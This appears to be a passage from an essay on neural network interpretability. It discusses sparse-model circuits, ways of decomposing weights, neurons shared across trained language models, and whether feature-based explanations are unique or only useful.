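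Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with everything else fixed at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The smaller circuits were also necessary, since the models did badly when the researchers ablated only the circuit.

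One task was to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. We can state each neuron's function in a few words and predict which mistakes would follow from removing it. Without the second neuron, for example, the model could still find the opening mark but couldn't copy its type.

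Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. The model averages the signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and uses a high average to identify a nested list. Suppose the signal is 1 for each open bracket and 0 for every other token. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 for one open bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The successful prediction is better evidence than an ablation alone, because it concerns how the undamaged model behaves on new inputs.

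Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to extend to the most capable systems. They analysed three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work. Even in these, they sometimes found redundant parts, which they merged by hand. They thought this was probably harmless, but warned that merging could hide superposition.

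It is also unclear how much we can learn about ordinary models from these circuits. In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between their activations at each layer. They gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark and changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark. When they translated this change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second test, on the ends of lines of code, worked less well. The ordinary model therefore has some pattern that corresponds to the sparse model's signal, but that pattern may not be a single neuron.

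### Taking the weights apart

Another proposal is to explain the weights instead of the activity. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but finds nothing comparable in ordinary models. For an ordinary model, researchers have to split the weights into more meaningful components first.

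Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, do this by writing a language model's weights as a sum of simple components, only a few of which should matter for any one input. They test this by removing many of the components that shouldn't matter, using an optimisation procedure to find the removals that do the most damage. This is a good precaution against redundancy, because the procedure would remove both h1 and h2 from the duplicates network and show that the network needs at least one of them. But the test doesn't tell us which of the two an explanation should mention.

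There is usually more than one way to split a set of weights into components. Suppose a layer copies two numbers, *a* and *b*. We could say that one component copies *a* and another copies *b*. Or we could say that one component passes on their average, (*a* + *b*)/2, and another passes on half their difference, (*a* − *b*)/2, since adding these gives *a* and subtracting the second from the first gives *b*. In both cases, the components add up to the same weights.

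Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, narrow the choice by tying each component to the features it reads or writes. If the model represents *a* and *b* as separate features, the first description is better. But their method learns the features and components together, so the choice of description is only as well determined as the features are. With a dictionary whose entries were the sum and difference of *a* and *b*, the second description would be better.

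### Whether separate networks share units

Each of these methods explains only one trained network, so a psychologist still needs to know whether other networks that learn the same task have the same parts.

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) were among the first to compare trained networks neuron by neuron. They tried matching single neurons with each other, one neuron with several, and groups with groups. They recognized from the start that two networks might share a region of activity without sharing any single neuron. Gerasimov and colleagues later found this for unstable features.

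*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared five GPT-2 models trained from different starting weights. Over 100 million tokens of text, only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had counterparts in the other models that were consistently active on the same inputs. Those neurons usually had clear interpretations. Some turned off attention heads, and others changed how widely the model spread probability across possible next words.

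If unit 123 is one of these few neurons, we can say that models of this kind regularly develop such a unit, and often what it does, which is something Green found missing. We can't say this of the other 95 to 99 per cent. But the comparison looked for single neurons with matching activity, so it would miss a feature that one model stores in one neuron and another spreads over ten.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a later study that also looked at five models, reports that shared neurons appear early in training and that over 80 per cent of them are still shared at later stages. Ablating them made the models' predictions significantly worse, with the largest effects in the first layer, so the shared neurons do contribute to the predictions.

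Networks can also resemble each other on a larger scale. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how a small language model's response to different kinds of text develops during training. The overall shape of the map was very similar in four models with different starting weights. One structure, related to the spacing of text, went through different stages in different models, and nobody yet knows why. A theory could posit the common shape without any particular neuron, much as Goldsmith wanted to posit attractors.

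All these comparisons are between models with the same design, so similar results may reflect that design as much as the task.

### Useful without being unique

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be the only correct one. Paulo and Belrose call a set of features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a network's activity, not a list of the features the network really uses. Leask and colleagues similarly advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that suits the task. For example, an engineer who wants to stop a model from giving dangerous advice can use any dictionary that lets her do so without causing other damage.

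Méloux and colleagues take this position seriously and compare it to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Physicists use whichever is more convenient. But competing circuits are not always equivalent in this way. They may make the same predictions for the test inputs but different ones for other inputs or for what happens after damage. Researchers can then test those predictions, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists.

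The reply also depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues mention a dispute over a method for finding where a network stores a variable. Critics said that its interventions could activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent how the network normally works. Defenders answered that the results still let them predict and control the output. The backup network shows how both sides could be right. h2 is as good a place to intervene as h1 if we only want to turn the output on, but it isn't what normally turns the output on.

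This is close to the instrumentalist view of posits, and an instrumentalist can justify having a dictionary of features by its usefulness. But if two dictionaries with mostly different entries are equally useful, their usefulness is no reason to prefer one set of entries to the other. A realist who wants to know what is in a reader's head can't accept either dictionary just because it works.
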